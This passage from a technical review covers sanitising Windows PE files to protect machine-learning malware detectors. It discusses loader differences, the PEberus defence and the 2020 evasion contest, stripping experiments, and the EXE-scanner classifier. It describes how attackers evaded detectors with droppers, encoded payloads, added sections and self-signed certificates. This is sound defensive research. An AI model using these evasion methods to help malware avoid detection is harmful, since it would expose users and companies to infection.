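Nisi and colleagues call this list exhaustive for their models, but they acknowledge that their method of listing differences doesn't guarantee finding all of them.

The fourth condition matters for a sanitiser that resets the DOS header and stub. An ordinary program can start in that area on Windows XP, but not on Windows 7 or 10, so on XP a reset might delete the program's first instructions.

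The versions also map different amounts of the header area. For files with normal alignment, Windows 7 and 10 map the first SizeOfHeaders bytes, while Windows XP maps up to 4,096 bytes regardless of that field. After an attacker shifts the example's sections by 512 bytes, the gap from byte 1,024 to byte 1,535 is mapped on Windows XP but not on Windows 7 or 10. A sanitiser can therefore remove the gap without touching mapped content only if its users don't run Windows XP.

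Nisi and colleagues then compared the Windows models with ClamAV, radare2 and YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns written by analysts. All three misread low-alignment files because they relied on the section table. ClamAV also accepted at most 96 sections, a limit that none of the three Windows versions enforces, so it couldn't fully apply its PE signatures to a program with more sections.

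The parser pefile, in the source code published by Debian, stops processing after 2,048 sections. If a sanitiser uses an incomplete list like this to calculate where the overlay starts, it may cut off the sections that the parser left out.

Some malware already has these properties. Over thirteen days in October 2020, Nisi and colleagues searched new uploads to VirusTotal for most of the conditions they had found, and for low alignment. They found 467 files, 73% of which were classed as malicious by at least 20 antivirus engines. Of the 467, 301 had low alignment and 77 had more than 96 sections. Many of those 77 had exactly 97 sections, one more than ClamAV's limit, which suggests that whoever made them chose the number on purpose. Still, VirusTotal received around three million Windows programs a week, so only about one upload in 12,000 matched.

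### A corpus of 99 malformed files

A newer collection covers more kinds of damage but supports weaker conclusions. OffSeq's *99 adversarial PE files* reprints a 2026 post by the developer of IOCX, who made 99 small files. Each has only one structural anomaly, so a tester can trace a tool's reaction to a single cause. The anomalies include overlapping sections, inconsistent headers, damaged signatures and tables that point outside the file.

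The developer ran six analysis tools on the files:

| Tool | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|
| radare2, PEview | Never crashed, but showed no sign of the anomalies |
| CFF Explorer | Corrected damaged values, which hid the anomalies |
| Detect It Easy | Ignored the structure and missed malformed header data |
| Ghidra | Rewrote or left out some values, and crashed on some files |
| IOCX | Kept the original bytes and reported the anomalies |

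CFF Explorer's behaviour is particularly risky for a sanitiser. If a parser silently corrects a value that Windows uses unchanged, the sanitiser works from a different layout than Windows does. A parser that reports the raw value at least makes it possible for the sanitiser to detect the conflict.

The post gives no counts for any of the tools, so it can't be used to rank them. IOCX also has an advantage because the corpus is part of its test suite. MalX Labs lists 45 of the 99 files as fully checked against the specification.

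It is also unclear how many of the files Windows would run. OffSeq describes them as loadable, but an earlier announcement by the developer, carried in ThreatCluster's *I’ve got 99 problems, and IOCX isn’t one*, describes them as "malformed-but-parseable". Windows can't necessarily load a file that a parser can read, and the reported results cover only the analysis tools. iocx_dev's July 2026 follow-up, *PE structural validation notes (delay-load, exports, VS_VERSIONINFO) + IOCX v0.7.5 release*, lists a systematic comparison of tools as work still to do.

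*Deterministic Adversarial PE Testing for Real‑World Loader Correctness*, a commercial collection from PAAX, reports that Windows mapped one malformed file as a data image while Ghidra 12.1 crashed on it. Ghidra's developers accepted the report and scheduled a fix for version 12.2. The example shows that Ghidra was too fragile, but it does not show that the file could run as a program, because Windows applies fewer checks to files that it loads only for their data.

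### Rejecting, modelling, comparing or mapping

The simplest response is to refuse to sanitise a file that the parser can't read reliably. The product can instead flag the file or run it in an isolated environment. It must not let the file through unexamined, or an attacker could use a malformed header to avoid the detector.

Rejecting every file that departs from the specification would raise too many false alarms to be practical, because irregular files are so common. Rejecting only the anomalies that make parsers read a file differently from Windows raises far fewer. Nisi and colleagues found such anomalies in just 3 of their 2,543 files from Chocolatey (0.12%), and all three contained only resources and no code. Exempting resource-only files would have removed every false alarm in the sample.

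But software from a package repository is fairly conventional. Hexacorn's *PE files and the DemoScene* describes tiny audiovisual programs by hobbyists who store code and data in header fields to save space. Windows runs these programs, but many PE viewers fail on them. Of the 301 low-alignment files from VirusTotal, 59 were flagged by fewer than five engines and may be harmless programs or malware that most engines missed. Low alignment is therefore a good reason to examine a file further but not to delete it.

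With a formal model of the loader, the sanitiser can check whether a particular version of Windows would load a file and which bytes it would map, so it needs to reject fewer files. Nisi and colleagues recommend that security tools let users choose which loader to imitate. A company that runs only Windows 10 could then remove the gap that Windows XP would map. The main drawback is the labour of reverse-engineering each new loader and keeping the model up to date. The newest loader in the published models is from a 2019 version of Windows 10.

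Defenders can avoid much of that work by running several existing parsers and flagging files on which they disagree. IOCX takes about 14 milliseconds to process a typical file, according to iocx_dev, so running three parsers of similar speed in sequence would take about 42 milliseconds, far less than a trial run. But agreement between parsers is weak evidence that they are right. ClamAV, radare2 and YARA would all have misread the layout of a low-alignment file in the same way.

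A defender can avoid these disagreements by having Windows map the file and passing the memory contents to the detector. The program doesn't have to run, because the kernel maps a file before executing any of the program's own code. On Windows 7 and 10, mapping removes overlays and gaps from normally aligned files without a separate calculation. It doesn't remove added sections, a rewritten DOS stub or the slack that shares a page with live content. The detector also needs training on memory contents instead of files. Mapping takes less time than running the program, but it requires a Windows machine for each version the defender wants to cover, and it exposes each machine's kernel to hostile files.

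An emulator can do the mapping without Windows. *Pinky* (2023) describes a malware analysis system with its own PE loader, built to imitate the Windows kernel as closely as possible. The loader correctly handled all the test files in Corkami, a public collection of unusual PE files, and every irregular but working sample that its developers had found in real use. This is better evidence that the loader matches Windows than a test on ordinary programs would be, but the two may still differ on files unlike any in either collection, and an attacker can look for such cases.

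For a product that already uses isolated environments, it is probably best to sanitise files with a conventional layout and map or run the rest in those environments. Most programs then go through the faster process, and the sanitiser does not need to determine which bytes of a malformed file are actually used.

### Checking that a stripped program still works

A defender can test a sanitiser by comparing what Windows maps before and after stripping. Let M(x) be the memory contents that one version of Windows creates from file *x* before the program's first instruction runs. If the sanitiser *S* removes only unmapped content, then

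M(S(x)) = M(x).

The tester has to load both files at the same address, because Windows otherwise adjusts the addresses stored in the program. If the sanitiser also resets slack or rebuilds the headers, the two results will differ in those places, and the tester should accept differences only there. The tester has to repeat the comparison for every version of Windows that users run.

Checking that the stripped file loads into memory exactly as the original did is the most useful test for a sanitiser that only prepares a copy for the detector, because it shows whether the detector receives everything that Windows would load. The test isn't enough if users will run the stripped file. An installer that has lost its overlay still passes, but it no longer works. Programs that check their own file for changes can fail in the same way.

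The tester must therefore also run the original and the stripped version in identical virtual machines and compare the files they write, the network connections they make and the system functions they call. Two runs of the same program often differ slightly, so the tester should run the original at least twice to measure the normal variation. Nisi and colleagues found that some valid files loaded but couldn't continue because libraries were missing. Both versions of such a program would fail identically, which wouldn't show that the sanitiser worked, so those files shouldn't count as successes.

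Even if *n* randomly chosen programs all behave the same after stripping as before, stripping could still break some others, with a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the share it breaks. For 1,000 programs without a failure, that limit is 0.3%, or 30 programs in a company that uses 10,000. The estimate also covers only what the programs did during the test. A program that reads its overlay only when the user opens the help menu will pass unless the tester opens that menu.

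## Two tested systems that strip or flag unused content

Each check or reset described so far protects against only some changes, so a defender needs several of them, plus a classifier for whatever is left. Two research groups built such combinations. PEberus, from 2020, flags unused content without changing the file, while the system that Abusnaina and colleagues tested in 2023 strips that content out. The malware and detectors in both tests are several years old, so the detection rates are out of date. The differences between protected and unprotected detectors are still useful because they help separate the effect of sanitising from that of the classifier.

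### The 2020 competition

Quiring and colleagues built PEberus for a public contest. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) announced two rounds. Defenders had until late July to submit detectors, and attackers then had six weeks to get malware past them. The previous year's contest had no round for defenders, and several researchers completely evaded all three detectors.

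A defence had to detect at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files, and process each file within five seconds. The time limit affected the choice of parser. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020), in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, describe a rival defence that first used pefile, which needed more than five seconds for some programs. They switched to LIEF, which took about two seconds but returned some header fields in a different form.

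CUJO AI, the security company that ran the contest, reports in *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* that only two teams submitted a working defence. The organisers added a third detector, a tree model trained on EMBER features, and made it available to everyone.

Attackers received 50 malicious programs. For each altered version they submitted, they learned only whether each detector flagged it. An evasion counted if the altered program still behaved like the original in an isolated environment. The maximum score was 150, and the number of queries decided ties. About 60 people registered, and five got working malware past at least one detector.

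A software fault in the contest's last five days made it accept programs that crashed, and the organisers later corrected the attackers' ranking. The fault didn't affect the most successful attack on PEberus, because Ceschin and Botacin had uploaded their final files on 6 September, twelve days before the end.

### How PEberus reaches a verdict

PEberus has three layers, and Ling and colleagues explain that it classifies a file as malware if any one of them raises an alarm.

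The first layer has three scanners, which look for non-zero bytes in slack space, an overlay that takes up a large share of the file, and duplicate sections. None of them changes the file, so the next layer still measures any added content they miss.

The second layer is a group of classifiers. One is a tree model that uses the EMBER features without the header measurements. Another is a monotonic model based on skip-grams, which are short sequences that may skip items in between. The group also includes signatures, patterns that analysts write to recognise known malware. PEberus uses the most suspicious verdict in the group, so harmless content that misleads one classifier can't override a detection by another.

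The third layer keeps a record of files that PEberus has already classified as malware and flags new files that closely match them. It targets attackers who submit many small variations of one program, as GAMMA does with its 510 queries. It works only if the attacker's attempts reach the same server, and an attacker who can test files on a private copy of the product leaves no record there.

Because one alarm is enough, the layers' false alarms add up. If the scanners, classifiers and memory wrongly flag shares *a*, *b* and *c* of harmless files, then

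total false positive rate ≤ a + b + c,

and the total reaches this limit when the layers flag different files. If the scanners used up 0.4 percentage points of the contest's 1%, for example, the classifiers and the memory might have only 0.6 left between them.

Signatures can quickly use up the false-alarm allowance. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, tested about 2,700 public rules, which wrongly flagged 0.96% of harmless files in one test set and 0.89% in another. A defender can raise a classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but a rule has no threshold, so the defender has to rewrite or drop it. Structural rules can cause far more false alarms. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), one rule caught almost all the adversarial files but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

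### What got past PEberus

Quiring and colleagues report an evasion rate of 23% for PEberus, compared with 58% and 94% for the other two defences. These rates depend on which attacks people chose to submit, so the results for individual attacks are more informative. The table shows how many of the 50 files Ceschin and Botacin's team got past each detector.

| Change to the malware | EMBER model | Their own defence | PEberus |
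|---|---|---|---|
| Text and random bytes appended | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Malware placed inside a dropper | 50 | Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 50 |
| Unused imports added to the dropper | 50 | 50 | 21 |
| Malware encoded inside the dropper | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Appending content failed completely against PEberus, and Quiring and colleagues found the same for added harmless content in general.

Self-signed certificates worked for 18% of the files. Anyone can issue their own certificate, so it is no evidence of who published a program. But a classifier may have learned that signed programs are usually harmless, and a certificate in the normal place doesn't break the format's rules. A defender can count a signature in a file's favour only if Windows trusts the certificate, as Incer and colleagues did in their monotonic model.

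The most effective evasion method was the dropper, a program that carries another program as data, writes it to disk and starts it. Ceschin and colleagues compiled theirs from source code, so an ordinary build tool wrote its headers, section table and padding. They stored the malware as a resource, which the dropper reads when it runs. To get every file past their own defence, they also had to add imported functions that the dropper never calls, copied from the Windows Calculator. A structural scanner finds nothing unusual in such a file, and a sanitiser that removed the resource would remove the malware from the copy the detector examines.

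PEberus still detected 29 of these 50 droppers until the team encoded the malware inside them. Encoding changes the stored bytes, which hides readable text and known byte patterns, so some part of PEberus must have recognised the malware within the resource. The signatures are an obvious candidate. The encoded droppers shared most of their code with the 29 detected earlier, so PEberus could have used its memory to match them to those earlier files, but it evidently didn't.

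Running these files would probably have exposed them, since the contest accepted them only if they behaved like the original malware. Ceschin and colleagues suggest that static detectors should extract embedded programs and try to decode them, but that takes time, and the contest allowed only five seconds.

Commercial products had similar trouble with malware inside another program. CUJO AI submitted ten of the contest's files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of engines detected the originals. The average was 65% for versions with added sections of meaningless data, 62% for the winning team's versions, and 53% for versions that CUJO AI packed into ordinary self-extracting archives. Removing the overlay would make such archives even harder to detect.

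### How much the scanners contributed

Every attack with added content failed against PEberus. Its scanners may be responsible, but other parts of the system could have stopped many of the same files, and Quiring and colleagues didn't publish results with individual components switched off.

The rival defence had no such scanners, yet appended bytes got only 8 of the 50 files past it. It was a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees, and it used header values, the names of imported functions and libraries, and counts of four kinds of text, such as web addresses. Of these, appended bytes can change only the text counts. The organisers' model used the full EMBER features, including the histogram of all byte values, and let 36 files through. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a defender can prevent many evasions by choosing which features to measure.

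Signatures also resist added content, because appending bytes to a file doesn't remove a pattern from its code. In the tests by Ponte and colleagues, rules that matched the original malware usually still matched after GAMMA had injected new sections. The rules alone detected 23% of the malware in one test set and 34% in a newer one. They might have covered more of the contest's files, since all 50 were real malware already in circulation.

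The memory probably contributed less. The winning team needed 741 queries for its 150 evasions, about five each, so a system that looks for repeated attempts had few to detect.

PEberus is good evidence that a layered defence can stop attacks that only add content, with a false positive rate below 1%. It doesn't establish how well the scanners would have worked alone or in front of a weaker classifier.

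### Three stripping steps and a test

Abusnaina and colleagues tested their steps separately. Padding removal cuts the overlay. Header stripping removes header and debugging information that the program doesn't need in order to run. Byte resetting writes zeros into the unused space between sections.

Their data consisted of 9,000 malicious programs, first seen between 2017 and 2020, and 8,817 harmless ones from standard installations of Windows XP to Windows 10. If two malicious files belonged to the same family and had the same measurements, they kept only the earlier one. They trained each detector on 6,000 malicious files from 2017 to 2019 and 6,000 harmless ones, then tested it on 3,000 malicious files from 2020 and the remaining 2,817 harmless ones. Splitting the malware by date makes the test harder and more realistic, because the detector has to recognise malware newer than anything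 it was trained on.

They trained a separate version of each detector for every sanitising step and for all three together, so a drop in detection after stripping can't come from training on one kind of file and testing on another.

The table shows the share of malware that the EMBER model detected at a false positive rate of 1%. In the attacks, Abusnaina and colleagues removed header information, appended content from Windows files, wrote random bytes between sections, or added Windows sections until the program had ten.

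| Sanitising step | No attack | Headers changed | Padding | Bytes between sections | Sections injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.46% | 7.30% | 2.37% | 52.92% | 30.73% |
| Padding removal | 50.63% | 6.50% | 50.63% | 46.78% | 39.00% |
| Header stripping | 33.20% | 33.20% | 0.20% | 35.65% | 17.78% |
| Byte resetting | 52.98% | 5.63% | 1.00% | 50.88% | 27.25% |
| All three | 24.53% | 24.53% | 24.53% | 5.70% | 17.46% |

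Without protection, padding reduced the number of detected files from 1,634 to 71. With padding removal, the detection rate was 50.63% whether or not the attacker had padded the file. The detector receives the same bytes in both cases, so this is the exact protection described in the first section.

Header stripping also gave the same result with and without its attack, but this test was less demanding because the attack only stripped the headers. Stripping them again changes nothing, so the two results had to match. The experiment didn't test an attack that writes new values into the headers. Stripping would protect against that only if it reset every field the attacker had changed.

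### The price in accuracy

Together, the three steps cut detection of unaltered malware from 54.46% to 24.53%, so the model missed another 898 of the 3,000 files. Header stripping caused most of the loss. Used alone, it lowered detection by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for padding removal and 1.5 for byte resetting.

The loss is much smaller when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it fell only from 91.15% to 87.82%. But the stripped model lost the most at very low false positive rates, which antivirus products need.

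Whether a step is worth its price depends on how much malware carries the change that it removes. Let *q* be the share of malware that an attacker has padded. The unprotected model detects 54.46% of the rest and 2.37% of the padded files, while the model with padding removal always detects 50.63%. The two are equally good when

54.46(1 − q) + 2.37q = 50.63,

which gives *q* = 0.07. Padding removal is therefore worthwhile if attackers pad more than about 7% of malware. The same calculation for header stripping gives 45%, so that step pays only if attackers change the headers of almost half of all malware. A defender can't treat *q* as fixed, though, because attackers are more likely to use a method once they find that it works.

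The loss from stripping might be smaller with other data. All the harmless programs came from Microsoft, and header values and debugging information probably make Microsoft's files easy to recognise. Stripping removes these clues, which may be less useful when the harmless software comes from many publishers. For padding removal, the test could understate the loss, because a standard Windows installation contains few of the installers that keep most of their content in an overlay and therefore lose the most.

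The EMBER model in PEberus also had no header measurements, but the whole system met the contest's requirement of 90% detection with at most 1% false positives. PEberus was tested on different malware, and it had other classifiers and signatures to make up for the missing information. Removing header values therefore doesn't have to halve the detection rate if the rest of the detector is strong enough.

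### A result that doesn't fit

One figure in the table contradicts the rest. After byte resetting, a file with random bytes between its sections should be identical to the sanitised original, so with all three steps the EMBER model should have detected 24.53% with or without the attack. The table reports 5.70% under attack. Abusnaina and colleagues write that resetting eliminates the attack, but they don't discuss this figure.

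An error in the EMBER measurement is more likely than a failure of byte resetting. If the sanitiser had missed some of the random bytes, other detectors' results might have changed too, but MalConv detected 40.75% with and without the attack, and a network that processes programs as greyscale images detected 45.46% both times.

Small differences elsewhere in the table may also be unreliable, because the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on only about 28 files, the highest-scoring of the 2,817 harmless ones. If a few of those scores change, the threshold moves, and the detection rate can change considerably. For example, with all three steps and random bytes between sections, the EMBER model detected 5.70% of malware at the 1% threshold but 34.78% at 3%.

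Padding slightly raised MalConv's detection rate, from 46.93% to 47.90%, although other researchers have found MalConv easy to evade with appended bytes. Abusnaina and colleagues didn't optimise the padding against any detector, so this result doesn't mean that MalConv resists an attacker who does.

### Describing each section separately

Even with all three steps in place, the EMBER model detected only 17.46% of malware with injected sections. Abusnaina and colleagues therefore designed a classifier whose description of the original sections stays the same when an attacker adds more. If *X* is the program, *P* the added part and *f* the description, they require

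f(X ∪ P) = f(X) ∪ f(P).

A list with one histogram per section meets this condition, because a new section adds an entry and leaves the others unchanged. A single histogram of the whole file fails because it mixes the bytes of *X* and *P*.

The classifier describes each section in several ways, including counts of its byte values, short byte sequences and readable strings. It makes each description a node in a graph and connects every pair of nodes from the same section, but none from different sections. A graph attention network then updates each node with information from its neighbours, and learns how much weight to give each one. The byte sequences in a section can therefore affect the node for its strings, but an injected section can't affect the nodes of other sections.

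The network has no negative weights, for the same reason as the monotonic models described earlier. A tree model makes the final decision from the network's output and from measurements of the whole file that additions can only increase, such as the lists of imported functions.

The next table compares the five detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, with no sanitising and with all three steps.

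| Detector | No attack, unsanitised | No attack, sanitised | Sections injected, unsanitised | Sections injected, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 54.46% | 24.53% | 30.73% | 17.46% |
| Monotonic EMBER | 33.70% | 27.87% | 17.77% | 26.74% |
| Image network | 52.17% | 45.46% | 31.63% | 42.12% |
| MalConv | 46.93% | 40.75% | 31.19% | 31.51% |
| Graph model | 50.50% | 51.74% | 48.93% | 51.33% |

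The graph model's robustness comes mainly from the classifier. Without sanitising, it still detected 48.93% of malware with injected sections, and the three sanitising steps added only 2.4 points. It also detected at least 48% of malware under each of the other attacks. Its detection rate on unaltered malware was about four points lower than the unprotected EMBER model's.

Sanitising mattered much more for the image network. Padding reduced its detection rate from 52.17% to 0.8%, and cutting the overlay restored it to 49.4%. Removing padding can therefore help a lot when a defender has to keep a detector of this kind, though switching to a different detector may reduce the need for sanitising.

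The tests don't cover two important cases, packed programs and attackers who adapt. Abusnaina and colleagues acknowledge that their model, like other static detectors, has trouble with packed programs because packing hides the content of the original sections. The attacks they tested were fixed in advance, whereas attackers in the 2020 contest could try something else after each failure.

### Mixed results from commercial engines

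Abusnaina and colleagues also submitted the malware to five commercial engines through VirusTotal. They didn't publish which engine produced which result. The table gives the detection rates.

| Engine | Original | Headers stripped | All three steps | Sections injected | Injected, then all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4% | 25.1% | 31.6% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 87.6% | 83.7% | 69.0% | 76.7% |
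| 3 | 73.2% | 83.4% | 75.2% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 83.0% | 78.9% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 87.1% | 92.6% | 60.9% | 58.9% |

Four of the five engines detected more of the original malware after it was sanitised. Abusnaina and colleagues think this is because sanitising removed content that malware authors had already added to avoid detection. The engines may instead have found the stripped files suspicious. The published results don't include the engines' false positive rates, so they don't show which explanation is right. Submitting stripped harmless programs would show this, because an engine that reacts to stripping would flag many of them too.

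After section injection, sanitising helped only the second engine noticeably. The other four detected about as much as before or slightly less.

### What came after

Mosquera's *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* describes another layered defence, which came second among the defenders in the next year's contest. It included models for only the section where the program starts, so content added to other sections couldn't influence them. Its last layer also had a random element, which made an attacker's queries less informative.

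CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that six defences qualified in 2021 and that less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best ones. For the first time, no attacker got a perfect score, but the leading attackers got between 25 and 32 malicious programs past all six defences. The evasion rate includes every failed attempt, so it is a poor guide to the chances of a skilled attacker who needs only one version of a program to get through.

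The EMBER model in the 2023 experiments was trained on 12,000 files, while the one in EXE-Bench, the 2026 comparison by Ponte and colleagues, was trained on about 600,000. With its threshold set at 1% false positives, the newer model reached an F1 score of 0.99 on files from the same period as its training data and 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022. It also ranked first for robustness without any sanitising. The 30-point loss that Abusnaina and colleagues measured may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model trained on this much data would lose from stripping. EXE-Bench doesn't test this, because it leaves out detectors that rely on other kinds of preprocessing.

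## Training a classifier to recognise the traces of modification

The scanners in PEberus apply hand-written rules, such as a limit on the overlay's share of a file. A defender can instead collect many modified programs and train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary software by their traces. Such a classifier can combine several weak signs, and the defender can retrain it when a new attack appears. However, it learns any difference that separates the two groups of training files, which may include differences unrelated to the modifications.

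*Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozák, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes EXE-scanner, a classifier of this kind trained on 100,000 harmless files and 119,411 adversarial executables. It works alongside an existing detector and examines only the files that the detector has labelled harmless.

### A second stage that can only add detections

Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the main detector flags file *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *g*(*x*) be the same for EXE-scanner. The verdict of the whole system is

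F(x) = max(f(x), g(x)).

Whenever the main detector flags a file, *F*(*x*) is 1, and EXE-scanner never examines it. The system therefore catches everything the main detector would catch alone, however badly EXE-scanner performs. This would not hold if EXE-scanner could also clear files that the main detector flagged.

Replacing the main detector with a newer version offers no such assurance. Suppose the old version detects 900 of 1,000 malicious files and the new one detects 950. The new version may detect 90 files that the old one missed, but miss 40 that the old one detected. A customer infected by one of those 40 will want to know why the product stopped detecting it. Researchers call these new misses negative flips. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* measured them in Android detectors and found that updates made the detectors miss up to 3–6% of the malware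 they had previously detected. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* argues that an update can also make a model easier to evade, even if its average accuracy improves.

As in PEberus, the second stage's false alarms add to those of the first. To keep the total from rising, the defender would have to raise the main detector's threshold, and the system could then miss malware it used to catch. The guarantee therefore holds only if the main detector's threshold stays the same. EXE-scanner also needs a very low false positive rate, because a main detector with a 1% false positive rate passes 99% of harmless files on to it.

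The 2025 study of detection rules by Ponte and colleagues used a similar arrangement. Their system first checked each file against public rules, then passed the files that no rule matched to a classifier. They trained the classifier only on such files, which removed 16,329 malicious programs from its training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, a system with a tree model did about as well as the same model trained on all the files, and better on newer files. But no later stage could correct the rules' false alarms, just as EXE-scanner cannot correct those of the main detector.

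### How much EXE-scanner adds

The table shows the share of adversarial executables that the main detector caught on its own and with EXE-scanner added. The last column gives the share of the main detector's misses that EXE-scanner caught.

| False positive rate | Main detector alone | With EXE-scanner | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.18% | 97.27% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 52.35% | 78.04% | 54% |
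| 0.01% | 31.94% | 71.10% | 58% |

At every setting, EXE-scanner detected more than half of the files that the main detector missed. It helps most at the strictest threshold because the main detector misses far more files there.

The false positive rates are less certain than the detection rates because Kozák and colleagues set the thresholds on the same test files that they used to measure the results. EXE-scanner caused no additional false alarms on these files, largely because of how they chose its threshold. The problem is greatest at a false positive rate of 0.01%, where a single false alarm among 10,000 harmless files reaches the limit. A defender should set the threshold on one collection of harmless files and measure the false alarms on another.

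### Adversarial training of the main detector

The usual alternative to a second classifier is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial executables to the main detector's training data, so the product needs only one model. However, retraining can cause negative flips, which Kozák and colleagues observed when they compared adversarial training with EXE-scanner.

Adversarial training can also be slow, especially for networks that read raw bytes, because the defender has to keep generating new attacks while the network learns. *EXE-Bench* left it out for this reason. The fastest published method that Ponte and colleagues considered took 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months. They trained the EMBER tree model on about 600,000 files in four minutes, not counting the time to calculate the features. A defender with a tree model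 can therefore retrain it quickly on a fixed collection of adversarial files, although the negative flips remain a risk.

### Which traces the classifier uses

A classifier's score doesn't show which measurements led to it. Kozák and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for one file among the measurements. The contributions, written φ, add up to the difference between the file's score and the average score:

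score of the file = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

SHAP calculates a measurement's contribution by adding the measurements to the model's input one at a time and recording how much each one changes the score. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

Suppose a model uses two features, the section count and the file size, and its average score is 0.2. One file scores 0.6 with only the section count, 0.4 with only the size, and 0.9 with both. If the section count is added first, it raises the score by 0.4 and the size then raises it by 0.3. If the size is added first, it raises the score by 0.2 and the section count then raises it by 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, the section count contributes 0.45 and the size contributes 0.25, which together account for the increase from 0.2 to 0.9.

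Kozák and colleagues applied SHAP separately to the files from each attack tool. The measurements that revealed the modifications included the section count, SizeOfHeaders, the byte histogram, printable strings and the file size. Added sections raise the section count and the file size, an enlarged DOS header raises SizeOfHeaders, and injected content changes the byte histogram and the strings. Kozák and colleagues found no clear trace of small changes to the DOS header.

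Overwriting the 58 free bytes before the PE header pointer changes at most 0.13% of the example file, so no byte value's share can change by more than 0.13 percentage points. The 2018 EMBER features also do not directly measure the DOS header. A classifier that relies on these features therefore has almost no trace of the overwrite to learn from.

The fixed reset described earlier removes this change without having to detect it. The classifier is more useful for added sections, which a sanitiser can't safely remove, because it can treat ten extra sections as evidence of modification and leave them in place.

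Small changes to the DOS header matter mainly for detectors that read raw bytes. A defender who uses MalConv could therefore reset the DOS header in MalConv's copy and give the original file to the trained classifier. The rebuilt copy alone would lack the evidence in SizeOfHeaders, because the sanitiser recalculates that field.

### Modified or malicious?

SHAP shows which measurements a model uses, but not whether they would separate harmless and malicious files outside the training data. File size may be unreliable, because almost every attack that adds content makes a file larger, and a classifier trained on the results can learn that large files are suspicious. If the harmless training files include few large programs, such as 50 MB installers, the classifier may not learn to distinguish them from inflated malware.

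Results on newer files suggest that the learned traces don't always carry over. On files from 2022 onwards, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, EXE-scanner raised the detection rate only from 69.58% to 69.70%. It recovered 0.4% of the malware that the main detector had missed, compared with 69% in the original test. The threshold was also out of date, giving a false positive rate of 3.51% on these files.

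The training data creates a more basic uncertainty about what the classifier learned. The malicious files had all been through an attack tool, while the harmless ones were ordinary programs. "Modified" and "malicious" were therefore the same label, and a classifier could score well by learning to detect either. Separating the two requires harmless programs modified in the same way.

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, produced modified harmless programs by reversing the goal of existing attack tools. These tools normally modify a malicious file until the detector classifies it as harmless. Kozák and Jureček used them to modify harmless programs from a clean Windows 10 installation until the detector classified them as malicious. Where a tool inserts content from harmless software, they supplied content from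 malware. Where a tool calculates which bytes would lower the malware score, they changed the calculation to find bytes that would raise it.

The table gives the share of modified files that each detector misclassified. MAB-Malware is a tool that tries combinations of changes and then removes the unnecessary ones.

| Attack | Detector | Malware called harmless | Harmless files called malware |
|---|---|---|---|
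| DOS header rewritten | MalConv | 93.05% | 71.88% |
| DOS header and stub rewritten | MalConv | 56.02% | 97.64% |
| DOS area extended | MalConv | 43.51% | 96.81% |
| GAMMA | MalConv | 36.29% | 16.32% |
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | 90.99% | 65.00% |
| MAB-Malware | EMBER tree model | 74.77% | 84.09% |

Neither direction is consistently easier. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because each tool produced a different set of files and Kozák and Jureček left out files that a tool hadn't changed.

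They did not test EXE-scanner on these programs, so what it learned remains unknown. Enlarging the DOS header raises SizeOfHeaders by the same amount in harmless and malicious programs, so a classifier that relies on this field would probably flag both. The added bytes differ, however, because they were chosen to push the score in opposite directions, so a classifier that relies on the byte histogram or strings might separate the two.

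These programs are also an imperfect test of EXE-scanner, because the attack modified them to look malicious. A fairer test would add the same harmless content to both harmless and malicious programs. EXE-scanner would be detecting the modification if it flagged both groups equally often, but would also be using information about the original program if it flagged mainly the malicious group.

A modification detector can still be useful. Ordinary programs seldom gain ten unreferenced sections after their publisher builds them, so a company may want to know about any file that has gained them. But personalised installers and commercial protectors also change finished programs. The company should therefore test a flagged file in a trial run or pass it to an analyst instead of blocking it immediately.

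The defender can also add modified harmless files to the training data. Kozák and Jureček's experiments give some indication of how this would affect the detection of ordinary malware. They trained tree models on 30,000 files, 10% of which were modified, and tested them on ordinary files from the EMBER collection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 86.07% if all the modified files were malicious, 83.88% if they were all harmless, and 86.43% with a mixture. Adding harmless files alongside malicious ones therefore didn't lower the detection rate in this test, although the test didn't measure how well the models resisted attacks.

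### A million harmless files

Whether a classifier is usable depends heavily on how rare adversarial executables are. Suppose a company scans a million harmless files and 1,000 adversarial executables. A false positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.01% would produce 100. The table combines these numbers with the detection rates of the main detector and EXE-scanner used together.

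| False positive rate | Adversarial files caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 973 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 780 | 1,000 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 711 | 100 | 88% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an analyst would have to check about eleven alarms to find one adversarial executable. Lowering the rate to 0.01% loses 262 detections but removes 9,900 false alarms, which is worthwhile if people have to examine each alarm. If an alarm only triggers an automatic trial run of a few seconds, 10,000 false alarms may be acceptable.

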